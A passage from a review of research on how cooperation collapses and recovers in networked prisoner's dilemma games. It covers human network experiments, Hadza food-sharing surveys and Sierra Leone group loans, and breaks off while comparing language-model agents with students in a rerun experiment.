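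A delay causes collapses only if the slower change eventually helps defectors. In the trust model of Pestelacci and colleagues, trust also takes time to build, but it strengthens ties between cooperators. No cycles appeared in that model's prisoner's dilemma. In the models of Akçay and of Cavaliere and colleagues, success leads to more ties, which make cooperators easier to exploit.

When agents learn from experience, how often they rewire their links can affect whether cooperation lasts. In *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025), hubs supported cooperation when rewiring was very frequent and, to a lesser extent, when it was very rare, but cooperation collapsed at an intermediate rate. In other models, cooperation does best at intermediate rates, so no single rate reliably prevents collapse.

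Mutation, meaning agents trying new strategies, affects how often cooperation collapses and how severely. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) studies agents on a grid, some of whom give up some of their payoff to identify defectors, which protects other cooperators. When mutation was rare, cooperation rose very high, but agents who exploited the group from within slowly accumulated and eventually destroyed that cooperation. When mutation was frequent, cooperation persisted but stayed mediocre. Average cooperation was highest at a moderate mutation rate, which shortened the periods of low cooperation without breaking up the cooperative groups.

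*Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback* (2025) reports irregular oscillations both with and without mutation, which continued even in very long simulations. The oscillations hardly affected the average share of cooperators, so that average would not have revealed them.

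## What people do in network experiments

Most of these collapses and recoveries depend on agents copying others who earn more. Experimenters test that assumption by giving volunteers places on a network and letting them play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for money. In each round, a player usually has to choose the same action towards all neighbours, as in the models.

### Whether people copy better earners

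Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 German students into groups of 16, who played for 25 rounds. In 15 groups, each player had a fixed place on a four-by-four grid with four neighbours. In the other 10, everyone moved to a random new place after each round. Players saw what their neighbours did and earned. The benefit of cooperation was three times its cost.

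At first, 62% of decisions on the fixed grid matched the copy-the-best rule. The share that didn't match fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% by the end. Players also switched strategy when none of their neighbours was using the other one. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, although this figure comes from only 45 decisions.

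Modellers would call these switches mutations, and they usually assume far lower rates. If all 16 members of a group cooperated and each had an independent 28% chance of defecting in the next round, the chance that none would defect would be about 0.5%. Traulsen and colleagues found no stable clusters of cooperators. Cooperation started at about 70% and declined similarly whether neighbours were fixed or changing.

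Even the 62% probably overstates how much people imitate. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the same data, the best earner in a neighbourhood was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, seemed to be copying the best earner. When the researchers shuffled the neighbourhoods in the data, so that real copying was impossible, people's choices still matched the best earner's nearly as often, though the small difference was statistically significant.

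*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) had already reported a larger test that closely followed the setup of Nowak and May's simulations. In it, 169 volunteers on a 13-by-13 grid each played with their eight neighbours. More than 70% of choices matched the copy-the-best rule, but no more than chance would produce. In questionnaires afterwards, nobody reported copying their most successful neighbour.

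Cooperation among the volunteers began above 50% and fell to around 20%, which also does not fit the rule of copying the best earner. In simulations with the same grid and payoffs, agents who followed that rule ended up with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, depending on the starting arrangement.

### Conditional cooperation

The volunteers responded more clearly to what their neighbours had done. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. Players who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, and sometimes less likely, as if exploiting them. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern "moody conditional cooperation".

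They had the same people play on one fixed grid, then with new neighbours every round, and finally on a second fixed grid. The number of players of each type changed between the two fixed grids:

| Type of player | First fixed grid | Second fixed grid |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 125 | 91 |
| Always or mostly defected | 41 | 69 |
| Always or mostly cooperated | 3 | 9 |

Cooperation on the second grid started at only 32%, so the players seem to have learned from the earlier rounds to expect less cooperation from each other.

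Later experiments confirm that people cooperate more with cooperative partners, but the "moody" part is less certain. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* reports that in small groups with fixed members, people cooperated more when others did, even when they had just defected. People may repeat actions that have worked well for them. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several rules for changing behaviour, and only learning from what worked reproduced all the experimental results.

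In the models, defection spreads through an established cluster because neighbours copy a defector that earns more than they do. If people are conditional cooperators, it spreads because they stop cooperating when too many of their partners have defected, whatever those partners earn. One defector should therefore have little effect on a player with many cooperating partners. But conditional cooperators would lack a route to recovery that many models rely on, in which defectors copy a surviving group of cooperators because it earns more.

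### Fixed networks

The shape of a fixed network might matter little to people who ignore their neighbours' earnings. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with 1,229 high-school students in Aragon, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a square grid with four neighbours each, and the other 604 played on a network where each student had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Many simulations had suggested that this kind of uneven network would be especially good for cooperation.

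The results for the two networks were almost identical. Cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then slowly to around 30% over 51 rounds. Students with more neighbours did not clearly cooperate more or less than others, although there were too few hubs to be sure. The students could see their neighbours' earnings, but differences in earnings did not predict what they did next.

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) showed that a fixed network can sustain cooperation among people. Players were arranged in a ring, each connected to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. In the laboratory, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds. Each had two neighbours, and cooperating gave a benefit six times its cost. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when players changed places every round.

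An online experiment with 1,163 people tested whether cooperation depends on the condition b/c > k, where b is the benefit of cooperating, c is the cost and k is the number of neighbours. Players had two, four or six neighbours, and the benefit was two, four or six times the cost. Each game lasted 15 rounds, but players did not know this. Cooperation dipped at first and then held steady in the three combinations that met the condition, but kept falling in the other six. Cooperators formed clusters only when the condition held, and in those games defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators.

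According to Rand and colleagues, most earlier experiments failed to find this effect because their payoffs did not meet the condition. The table uses their calculations, including an equivalent of b/c for payoffs that do not divide neatly into a benefit and a cost.

| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Average number of neighbours | Cooperation with fixed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | Declined |
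| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | 5.67 | 8 | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 5.67 | 3.13 | Declined |
| Rand and colleagues, condition met | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Held steady |

The Spanish experiment is the exception, because cooperation declined there even though both networks met the condition. Rand and colleagues point out that the experiment used each network only once, which gives two independent observations. They also suggest that its high-school students may have experimented more than older players.

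Experimenting breaks up clusters of cooperators. In the online games that met the condition, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1% of the time. With that much experimentation, the theory requires b/c to be above 4.99 instead of 4 when everyone has four neighbours. If the requirement kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 5.67 when people experimented about 9% of the time. The Spanish students could easily have experimented more than that, since the rate in the study by Traulsen and colleagues was 28%. However, people may also experiment less because cooperation is going well. In the games that did not meet the condition, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1% of the time.

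The condition's success is surprising because Ohtsuki and colleagues derived it for agents that succeed or fail according to their payoffs. Rand and colleagues offer another explanation. A cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour gains b and loses kc, so it comes out ahead exactly when b/c > k. With four neighbours, it gains 2 points per round if the benefit is 6 and loses 2 if the benefit is 2. People who are willing to cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would therefore follow the condition without copying anyone. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated players who learned from their own results also cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one when b/c was 6 and k was 2, but not when b/c was 2.

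More recent theory supports the view that the shape of the network usually matters little. In *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025) calculated how much cooperation the rules of behaviour measured in earlier experiments would produce on any fixed network. If people respond to the share of their neighbours who cooperate, cooperation is about 35% on every network, and influence from neighbours accounts for only 7 percentage points of that. If they respond to the number of cooperating neighbours instead, each extra tie per person adds about half a percentage point. This fits the Spanish results well. But the rules come from one game, and the ring experiments suggest that people behave differently when cooperation earns them more.

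### Letting people choose their partners

Cooperation usually lasts longer in experiments where people can change partners. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared networks that changed at different speeds. Nearly 800 volunteers played in groups of 20 to 30, according to the Harvard Gazette (2011). The benefit of cooperating was twice the cost, and players had about three partners on average.

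*Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure with Unreliable Reputation* reports that cooperation stayed at around 60% throughout when 30% of all pairs, the highest rate tested, had a chance to make or break a tie in each round. Cooperation declined when players could rarely change their ties, when ties were fixed, and when the experimenters reshuffled them at random. Players tended to leave defectors and form ties to cooperators.

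Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave people more control over their ties than the earlier experiment, in which players could change only randomly selected ties and could not refuse a new partner. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, starting with five partners each. Players could see what everyone had done in the last five rounds and choose whom to approach or drop. Either partner could end a tie, but both had to agree to a new one. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with language-model agents.

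When players could change partners at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game. Near the end, it fell as low as it did when partners were fixed. Even one change every three rounds, or three in a whole game, raised cooperation significantly. Models such as that of Santos and colleagues need much faster rewiring, perhaps because their agents choose partners with little information and cannot foresee losing them.

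These results come from a small pool of experienced players. Wang and colleagues ran 94 games with 108 people, so each played about 21 games on average. Their statistical analysis allowed for repeated play, but people new to the game might have behaved differently.

Players rarely punished defectors by cutting ties with them, contrary to what most models assume. Only 10% of tie changes were cuts, and cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals. The payoffs help explain this. A cooperator earned 4 points from another cooperator and lost 1 to a defector, while a defector earned 7 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector. A cooperator therefore gained 4 points by adding a tie to another cooperator, but only 1 by dropping a defector.

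In some games, nearly everyone had a tie to everyone else by the fourth round. If one of the 24 players then defects, each cooperator earns 87 points. A cooperator could earn 88 by cutting its tie to the defector, or 155 by defecting too, if the others stay the same. When defectors appeared in the later rounds, cooperators often defected rather than cut ties, and defection spread. In the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, too, long cooperation makes the network denser and a defector more dangerous.

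Wang and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points to a defector and two defectors each lost 1. This made dropping a defector worth more than adding a cooperator. Cuts rose to 22% of tie changes, and cooperation lasted longer. In seven of the nine games where ties could change, more than 90% of players cooperated in nine of the 12 rounds. Defection remained tempting, since a lone defector with 23 cooperating partners still earned 161 points, but cooperators now lost more by keeping a defector as a partner.

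### When ties change too fast

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, by Hirokazu Shirado and colleagues (2013), tested nine conditions covering the whole range of rewiring speeds. It placed 1,529 people in 90 networks averaging 17 people each. They played 15 rounds without knowing how long the game would last. Cooperating cost 50 units per partner and gave each partner 100.

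Cooperation was highest when people could change their ties at an intermediate speed. At low speeds, people kept many ties, even to defectors. At high speeds, defectors attached themselves to cooperators faster than cooperators could leave them, and many cooperators responded by defecting.

The rule for forming ties probably contributed to the problem when rewiring was fast. In each round, the experimenters picked some pairs at random, and one randomly chosen member of each pair decided alone whether the two would have a tie. Suppose cooperators always reject defectors, while everyone wants ties to cooperators. Once every pair has been picked several times, a lone defector in a group of 17 would have ties to about eight of the 16 cooperators, because the defector makes the decision half the time. The defector would earn about 800 units per round, and each cooperator about 725. Faster rewiring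 could not remove this advantage, because cooperators could not refuse a tie when the defector was deciding.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, new ties needed both partners' consent, and more frequent changes kept improving cooperation, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The two experiments also differed in their payoffs and in how much players knew about each other, so consent may not fully explain their different results. Still, the difference in consent rules is a reason to be careful when comparing rewiring speeds across experiments.

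### Sorting or the threat of being left

Letting people change ties could help cooperation because cooperators might sort themselves into clusters, or because people might cooperate for fear of losing partners. An early experiment, reported in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, found evidence of sorting. People played a separate repeated game with each partner and could break ties. They mostly broke ties with defectors, and the clusters that formed consisted mainly of cooperators.

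In an experiment that Bednarik and colleagues published in 2014, people had to pay to form new ties. When the price was high, they broke so few ties that the network hardly changed, yet cooperation stayed high. Cooperators therefore had little chance to sort themselves into clusters, which suggests that the possibility that a partner would leave mattered more than the clusters. Models in which agents only copy each other don't include this effect.

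The threat of losing partners does not work equally well on everyone. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* classified participants as prosocial or egoistic, then placed them in networks of one type or an even mixture of both. Being able to change partners increased cooperation only among the prosocial participants, who also kept their partners longer and earned more. Losing a partner may not have been much of a punishment for defectors, because participants knew nothing about the past behaviour of possible new partners. A defector could therefore start again with strangers, as in the model of Immorlica and colleagues.

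People can also deter defectors without leaving them if they can treat each partner differently. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, found conditions in which people cooperated as much on fixed networks as on changing ones. According to Northwestern University's summary, this happened when players could choose a separate action for each partner.

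This is unsurprising because two defectors earned nothing from each other in that game, so defecting against one bad partner had the same effect on earnings as cutting the tie. A player who must treat all partners alike can punish one defector only by also hurting every cooperator. Many experiments and models that find cooperation fragile on fixed networks have this restriction, which real relationships often lack. But choosing separately for each partner may not always be enough, since people in the early link-breaking experiment also played a separate game with each partner and still cooperated more when they could leave.

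### The dispute over reputation

Melamed and colleagues ran a study with 2,675 participants to separate two factors that earlier experiments had mixed together, the freedom to change partners and knowledge of how possible partners have behaved. Players started with an average of four partners, in either a random or a clustered network, and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost 50 units and gave the partner 100. Players choosing new partners had information about those partners' reputations in only some conditions.

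When people could change ties in every round, nearly everyone was cooperating after two or three rounds, whether or not they knew others' reputations. Melamed and colleagues concluded that reputations affect whom people choose, but that the freedom to change partners is what drives cooperation.

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues disagreed in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018). They pointed out that even in the "no reputation" condition, players knew each current partner's last action, both when choosing their own action and when deciding which tie to cut. They regarded that knowledge as a form of reputation.

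*Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which cooperation declined rapidly when players had no information about anyone's actions. When players had information, they judged others by a weighted average of each other's most recent action and past record. Cooperators clustered together more, and their ties lasted longer, when players could see a longer record.

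Much of the disagreement is about what counts as reputation. The two sets of results are compatible if people need to know how their current partners behave but don't need information about strangers. This also fits the active-linking model, in which defectors can invade if agents misjudge their partners too often.

However, the no-information condition does not show why cooperation failed. Players who cannot see what their partners do cannot tell which ones to leave, but they also cannot respond to an individual partner's defection in any other way. Conditional cooperation might have broken down even if everyone had kept the same partners.

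Results also differ on whether more information raises cooperation. PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* describes a study in which cooperation was almost twice as high when players could see everyone's past actions as when they could see only their own partners'. But *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) found no such benefit among 156 people who played in groups of six. In the experiment by Melamed and colleagues, cooperation was already so close to 100% that extra information could hardly have raised it.

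Unreliable information can make changing ties less effective at protecting cooperators. *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022) found that when reputations were uncertain, people were slower to cut ties and quicker to forgive. Cooperators clustered less, and cooperation fell. People probably hesitated because they risked dropping a good partner by mistake.

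### Defectors in a cooperative group

Few of these experiments directly test whether established cooperation can withstand a defector. The ring experiments come closest. Cooperators in the middle of cooperative clusters defected in about one decision in 20, yet overall cooperation held steady in the second half of the game. Under those payoffs, clusters could withstand regular defections by their own members.

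Clusters of cooperators did not always last. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, people could move around a grid, and the clusters that formed soon dissolved from the edges inward. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* found that both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours on fairly fixed networks, but only selfishness spread when people had more control over their ties. People on these changing networks were still fairly likely to return to cooperation whatever their neighbours did, which could help a group recover from a few defections.

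In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts put one computer-controlled player in each of four groups and had it contribute either everything or nothing to a common pool. Each of these players did the same thing in every round, so the groups with free riders had no chance to establish cooperation first.

Most of the experiments are also short. Those in which people could change partners typically lasted 12 to 16 rounds, and the longest on fixed networks lasted fewer than 60. A short experiment could miss a slow collapse, since a group with a 1% chance of collapsing in each round has an 86% chance of lasting 15 rounds but a 37% chance of lasting 100. A short game can also make cooperation look less durable than it would be in a lasting relationship. The players in the experiment by Wang and colleagues knew when the game would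 end, and near the end they had little to lose by defecting.

Group size also limits the comparison with the models. The changing networks had about 17 to 30 people, while Zimmermann and colleagues simulated thousands of agents. They also tested their simulated network by letting it settle and then making its best-connected cooperator defect, and none of these experiments repeated that test on people.

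## Cooperation over weeks and years in real groups

A few researchers have followed cooperation for much longer than the network experiments lasted, in daily games over a month, in hunter-gatherer camps over six years and in groups of borrowers over five years. They all observed cooperation that was already common, but none introduced a defector into a settled network.

### A month of daily games

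*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 113 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiment ran for 20 consecutive weekdays, and 94 people completed it. Each day they played 20 games, each with a new, anonymous partner chosen at random. A game lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1.

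Everyone knew when a game would end, so self-interested players had a reason to defect in the tenth and last round, when their partners could no longer retaliate. Players who expected this had a reason to defect in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Economists call this unravelling.

More than 80% of players cooperated in the first round on day 1. Cooperation began to unravel over the first week, as the first defection in a game tended to come earlier each day. After day 7, the daily changes were too small to detect. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout the month.

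Most players (58) learned to cooperate until a late round and then defect. The other 36 (38%), whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, kept cooperating to the end of a game unless their partner defected first, and did so in at least 80% of their games from day 7 onwards. They earned less than the other players on every day after the first, so agents that copy higher earners would have abandoned this strategy. A single session would have overstated the number of resilient cooperators, because some players started out the same way but gave up after days of being exploited.

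Mao and colleagues simulated 100 agents to find out whether unravelling had stopped or only slowed. Some were resilient cooperators, who never changed. The others kept track of how past partners had behaved and tended to defect in the round with the highest expected payoff. Cooperation unravelled completely without resilient cooperators. When they made up 40% of the agents, it held for at least 4,000 games, ten times the length of the experiment. The critical share for sustaining cooperation was about 10%.

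The payoffs explain that threshold. The table shows what one more player would earn over a whole game if everyone except the resilient cooperators defected from the first round.

| Player's plan | Against a resilient cooperator | Against anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Defect from round 1 | 34 | 30 |
| Cooperate until round 10, unless the partner defects first | 52 | 28 |

The second plan earns more on average if more than 10% of partners are resilient cooperators. A small minority of resilient cooperators can therefore make it worthwhile for selfish players to cooperate for most of a game, even if nobody can choose partners.

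Experience can have a different effect when people choose their partners. *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation* (Mason, Suri and Watts, 2014) analysed 571 online experiments run over two years, including those of Wang and colleagues. When players could change ties, experienced players cooperated more in the early rounds and then stopped more abruptly near the end. In a game on fixed networks, where players paid into a common pool, experience made them less generous, and their initial contributions halved over about 110 games. But people chose how many games to join, and the games differed in other ways, so the freedom to change ties may not explain the difference.

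### Hadza camps

The Hadza of northern Tanzania live in camps of about 30 people and share much of their food. Around 200 to 300 of them still get most of their calories by hunting and gathering. Whole camps move every four to eight weeks, and individuals can join or leave as they like.

Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012), in *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers*, mapped the ties among 205 adults in 17 camps by asking whom they would like to live with next and by giving each person three sticks of honey to pass on anonymously to others in the camp. They measured cooperation with a separate game, in which each player received four sticks of honey and privately decided how many to donate to a common pot. The researchers added three sticks for each one donated, then divided the pot equally among the players. In a camp with 12 players, a donor got back a third of a stick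 for each one donated.

Donations varied less within camps, and more between them, than they did when the researchers shuffled the donations among all players at random. Cooperators also tended to have ties to other cooperators. For each extra stick a person donated, each of their friends donated about 0.13 more sticks in the network of preferred campmates, and about 0.21 more in the network of gifts. Generous donors were not more popular overall.

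Cooperators might cluster in camps because they chose each other or because campmates influenced each other, and one survey cannot separate the two explanations. *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (Kristopher Smith and colleagues, 2018) combined the original 2010 survey with new ones from 2013, 2014 and 2016. The data covered 383 people in 56 camps, including 137 people who took part in at least two surveys.

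Cooperators were grouped together in all four surveys. Differences between camps accounted for 26%, 33%, 24% and 39% of the variation in donations, more than chance would produce. Yet on average only 21.9% of a person's campmates in one survey still lived with that person in the next, according to Smith's dissertation, *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation* (2019).

A person's donation in one survey did not predict their donation in the next, and people who had donated similar amounts were no more likely to live together later. But people donated more when their current campmates did, by about half a stick for each extra stick the campmates donated on average. The estimates ranged from 0.36 to 0.79 of a stick, depending on the years and on what else the analysis took into account.

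These results count against the idea that cooperators with a fixed character seek each other out, as agents do in many partner-choice models. They are weaker evidence that campmates influence each other, because people's donations will resemble their campmates' if donations differ between camps for any reason. In 2013, willingness to gamble honey also clustered by camp, which suggests that recent good or bad luck might affect a whole camp at once. Donations still clustered after Smith allowed for this. Camp size may also matter, because a donated stick returns less to the donor in a larger camp, and people in larger camps did donate less.

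The game may also not reflect everyday sharing. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* describes a later game in which 117 Hadza adults could anonymously give tokens representing food to another person or take tokens for themselves, and many took everything. Some of the sharing in camps may therefore depend on other people seeing the food and expecting a portion.

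### Loans in Sierra Leone

Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, studied 7,108 people who had loans from the same lender in Sierra Leone between 2005 and 2011. The borrowers were in 1,589 groups, typically of five people, and each group repaid its loan in monthly instalments. If a group did not repay in full, every member lost access to future credit. The researchers analysed 47,931 payments and interviewed 64 borrowers and nine of the lender's staff.

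The researchers measured cooperation in two ways. The financial contribution rate is the percentage of a monthly instalment that the group paid within 30 days. The cooperative effort rate depends only on how soon the group made its first payment, however small. It is 100% for a payment on time, 50% for one 15 days late and 0% if the group paid nothing within 30 days. The second measure helps distinguish groups that were unwilling to pay from groups that could not pay much.

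The contribution and effort rates both started high and declined during each loan. In groups that went on to another loan, the contribution rate fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points per month and the effort rate by 0.97. When the next loan began, they rebounded by about 4.2 and 2.9 points, respectively, then declined again. With each new loan, the rebound was larger but the subsequent decline was faster.

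The lender refused new loans to many groups that had paid late or incompletely, so the remaining groups were unusually cooperative. Only 197 groups received a fifth loan, and even their payments declined and rebounded in this way.

Sabin and colleagues attribute the decline to fading motivation. Borrowers described fellow members as "relaxed", "lethargic" and "tired of paying". Before each new loan, the lender's staff reminded the group of its shared responsibility, which seemed to revive members' motivation for a while. If people had been learning that they gained by defecting, their cooperation should not have recovered each time. Strategic defection also explains the decline poorly, because a borrower who planned to cheat would do better to stop paying immediately than to pay for months and then lose access to credit anyway. The researchers also doubt that members were running out of money,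 since payments often improved towards the end of a loan and groups in default rarely used their required emergency savings.

However, a new loan brings members money as well as a reminder, and the sum is often larger than before. About 18% of groups also shrank between loans, most often because they removed a member who had defected. The study therefore cannot show how much of the rebound came from the reminder.

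The borrowers also did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of five members owes 20 units, and the group must pay 100 to keep its access to credit. If the others have paid 80, the fifth member's 20 units secure the next loan for everyone, so paying can be the selfish choice. That member may still be tempted to pay 10 and hope someone else covers the rest. As in a coordination game, full repayment and no repayment can both be equilibria. Cooperation declined even though members had more incentive to cooperate than they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

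Defection was common but rarely caused a collapse. In 32 of the 35 groups covered by the interviews, at least one member had paid less than their share at some point. In 22 groups, members missed payments and later resumed them. Defection spread from one member to another in only three groups, and everyone stopped paying in only one. This pattern is very different from the avalanches in Zimmermann's model.

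### What the researchers could observe

Each study measured some of the quantities that the models track, but none measured them all.

| | Month-long experiment | Hadza surveys | Sierra Leone loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | None, because partners changed at random | Campmates in each survey; preferred campmates and gifts in 2010 | Who belonged to each group, but not how members' relationships changed |
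| Strategies | Every choice | One donation per person per survey | Group payments only; individual behaviour through interviews |
| Payoffs | Every payoff | Honey in the game, but not the gains from everyday sharing | Loans and payments, but not each member's net gain |
| Entry and exit | No newcomers; 19 people dropped out | Changes between surveys, but not individual moves | Groups losing access to credit; changes in group size between loans |

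No study followed both ties and individual choices continuously over a long period, which is the most important gap in the evidence. Researchers therefore could not see whether cooperators left a defector before others began to defect. In many of the models, the outcome depends on which happens first.

### What the models leave out

Institutions can support cooperation even when the ties between people do not. The lender in Sierra Leone sets deadlines, reminds borrowers of their duties and makes future credit depend on repayment. But when one member defaults, it punishes the whole group, including those who paid. In a model with rewiring, a cooperator can drop a defector and keep its other partners, whereas a borrower can't leave a defector until the loan ends. Until then, the borrower must cover the defector's share or risk losing credit too.

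Group members can also punish each other. In the earlier example of five cooperators with b = 3 and c = 1, a member who defects earns 12 instead of 8. If each of the other four imposed a penalty of more than 1, defecting would earn less than cooperating. But if punishing someone lowers the punisher's own payoff or is unpleasant, each member would prefer to leave it to the others.

Close friendships can make this worse. Sabin and Reed-Tsochas (2020), in *Able but Unwilling to Enforce*, found that more closely connected lending groups repaid better only up to a point. Beyond that, members' reluctance to punish each other outweighed their greater power to do so. Groups split into disconnected subgroups also did worse. Their members were more willing to punish someone in another subgroup but had little influence over them. In Spencer's model, separate groups keep defection from spreading, but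 people who must repay a loan together cannot separate.

Kinship gives people another reason to help. Under Hamilton's rule, a benefit to a full sibling counts half as much as a benefit to oneself, so helping a sibling is worthwhile when b = 3 and c = 1. But people may be reluctant to abandon or punish a relative who exploits them. Neither effect can explain most of the cooperation in these cases, because a Hadza camp includes, on average, fewer than two of a person's closest relatives, and the lender did not allow parents, siblings or spouses to join the same group.

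Reputation lets people avoid a defector they have never dealt with, but only if they judge each other accurately. When Hadza adults in 12 camps ranked their campmates, they agreed little about who was generous (median agreement was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 for hunting ability). Smith also found that they had only a weak preference for living with people of good character and a stronger one for living with good hunters. If generosity changes from year to year, a reputation for it helps little in choosing a campmate. Yet *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports that people know the reputations of those in neighbouring camps, and cites evidence that a preference for people seen as generous affects who lives where. Researchers have not settled how much reputation matters among the Hadza.

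The difficulty of leaving a group can help or hurt cooperation. Hadza have few possessions to carry, so both an exploited cooperator and a defector in search of new partners can move easily. If moving were harder, cooperators might be stuck with defectors, but people would also have more time to build reciprocal relationships. Daniel Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) studied the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, and found more reciprocal sharing in camps whose membership changed less (*Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*). In most of the models, by contrast, a new partner is as valuable as an old one who behaves the same way.

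People may also share for reasons unrelated to their partners' past cooperation. In another study of the Agta, *A friend in need is a friend indeed*, people gave according to need, and cooperators favouring each other did not explain their choices. Someone who takes food and gives none back may be sick, even if they would look like a defector in a model.

### Whether to use simple models anyway

Simple models are useful mainly because nobody can rerun a society with one thing changed. After a month, Mao and colleagues could not tell from their data alone whether cooperation had stopped declining or was declining too slowly to notice. They used a model to explain why the decline might have stopped and to predict how many committed cooperators would be needed to stop it, which other researchers can now test. A model with dozens of realistic details might fit the same data equally well, but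 it would be hard to know which details mattered.

Observation can also contradict the assumptions of simple models. Many partner-choice models require people to differ consistently in how cooperative they are, but the Hadza surveys found no sign of this. Relying only on field studies would not remove the problem of generalising either. In William & Mary's *New study shows how — and why — cooperation declines over time*, Reed-Tsochas calls the Sierra Leone setting "very specific", though he believes the findings reflect fundamental aspects of human behaviour.

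The case against is strongest where a model's prediction of stability depends on how agents change their behaviour. The usual rule of copying higher earners would have underestimated how long the resilient cooperators would keep cooperating. In Sierra Leone, members seem to have paid less because they grew tired of paying, even when defecting put their future credit at risk. A model that leaves out this fatigue could overestimate how long cooperation would last there. Making the network ties more realistic would not correct either error.

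Even the model that Mao and colleagues fitted to their own players assumes that resilient cooperators never give up. The researchers identified these players by their behaviour up to the last day, so the experiment cannot show how many would have given up later. If a tenth of those remaining gave up each month, their share would fall from 38% to below the critical 10% in about 13 months, and the model predicts that cooperation would then unravel.

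A step in a simulation has no fixed length in days or years, so a cluster that survives 10,000 steps might correspond to cooperation that lasts a month or a century. To convert steps into days or years, researchers would need to measure how often people reconsider their behaviour and how quickly they leave bad partners. Without those rates, they can use a model to help identify what might protect cooperation in a real group, such as the ability to recognise and leave defectors, but not to predict how long that cooperation will last.

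## Whether language-model agents behave like people in network games

In a newer kind of artificial society, a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots, makes each agent's decisions. In every round, a program sends the model a separate message for each agent, explaining the game and listing the neighbours' last moves and often their earnings. The model replies with that agent's move, and the program works out the payoffs. Researchers don't have to choose an imitation rule, and they can still rerun the society with one thing changed.

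Some researchers instead have the model write a complete strategy in advance. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) let such strategies compete in simulated evolution and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But these simulations can help explain how long human cooperation lasts only if the agents respond to their partners as people do.

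### A human experiment rerun with language models

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to repeat the Spanish experiment in which students cooperated about equally on a square grid and on an uneven network. They kept the same networks and payoffs. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The researchers called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma. They also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which substantially affected the agents' behaviour.

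The researchers first tested nine freely available models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families on the grid. Some models cooperated far more than others. The rest of the study used a version of Llama 4 because its average level of cooperation was closest to the students'.

As in the experiment, cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, and it was similar on the two networks. The table compares, in percentage points, average cooperation and its standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differed.

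| Network | Students' average | Agents' average | Students' standard deviation | Agents' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed ties | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
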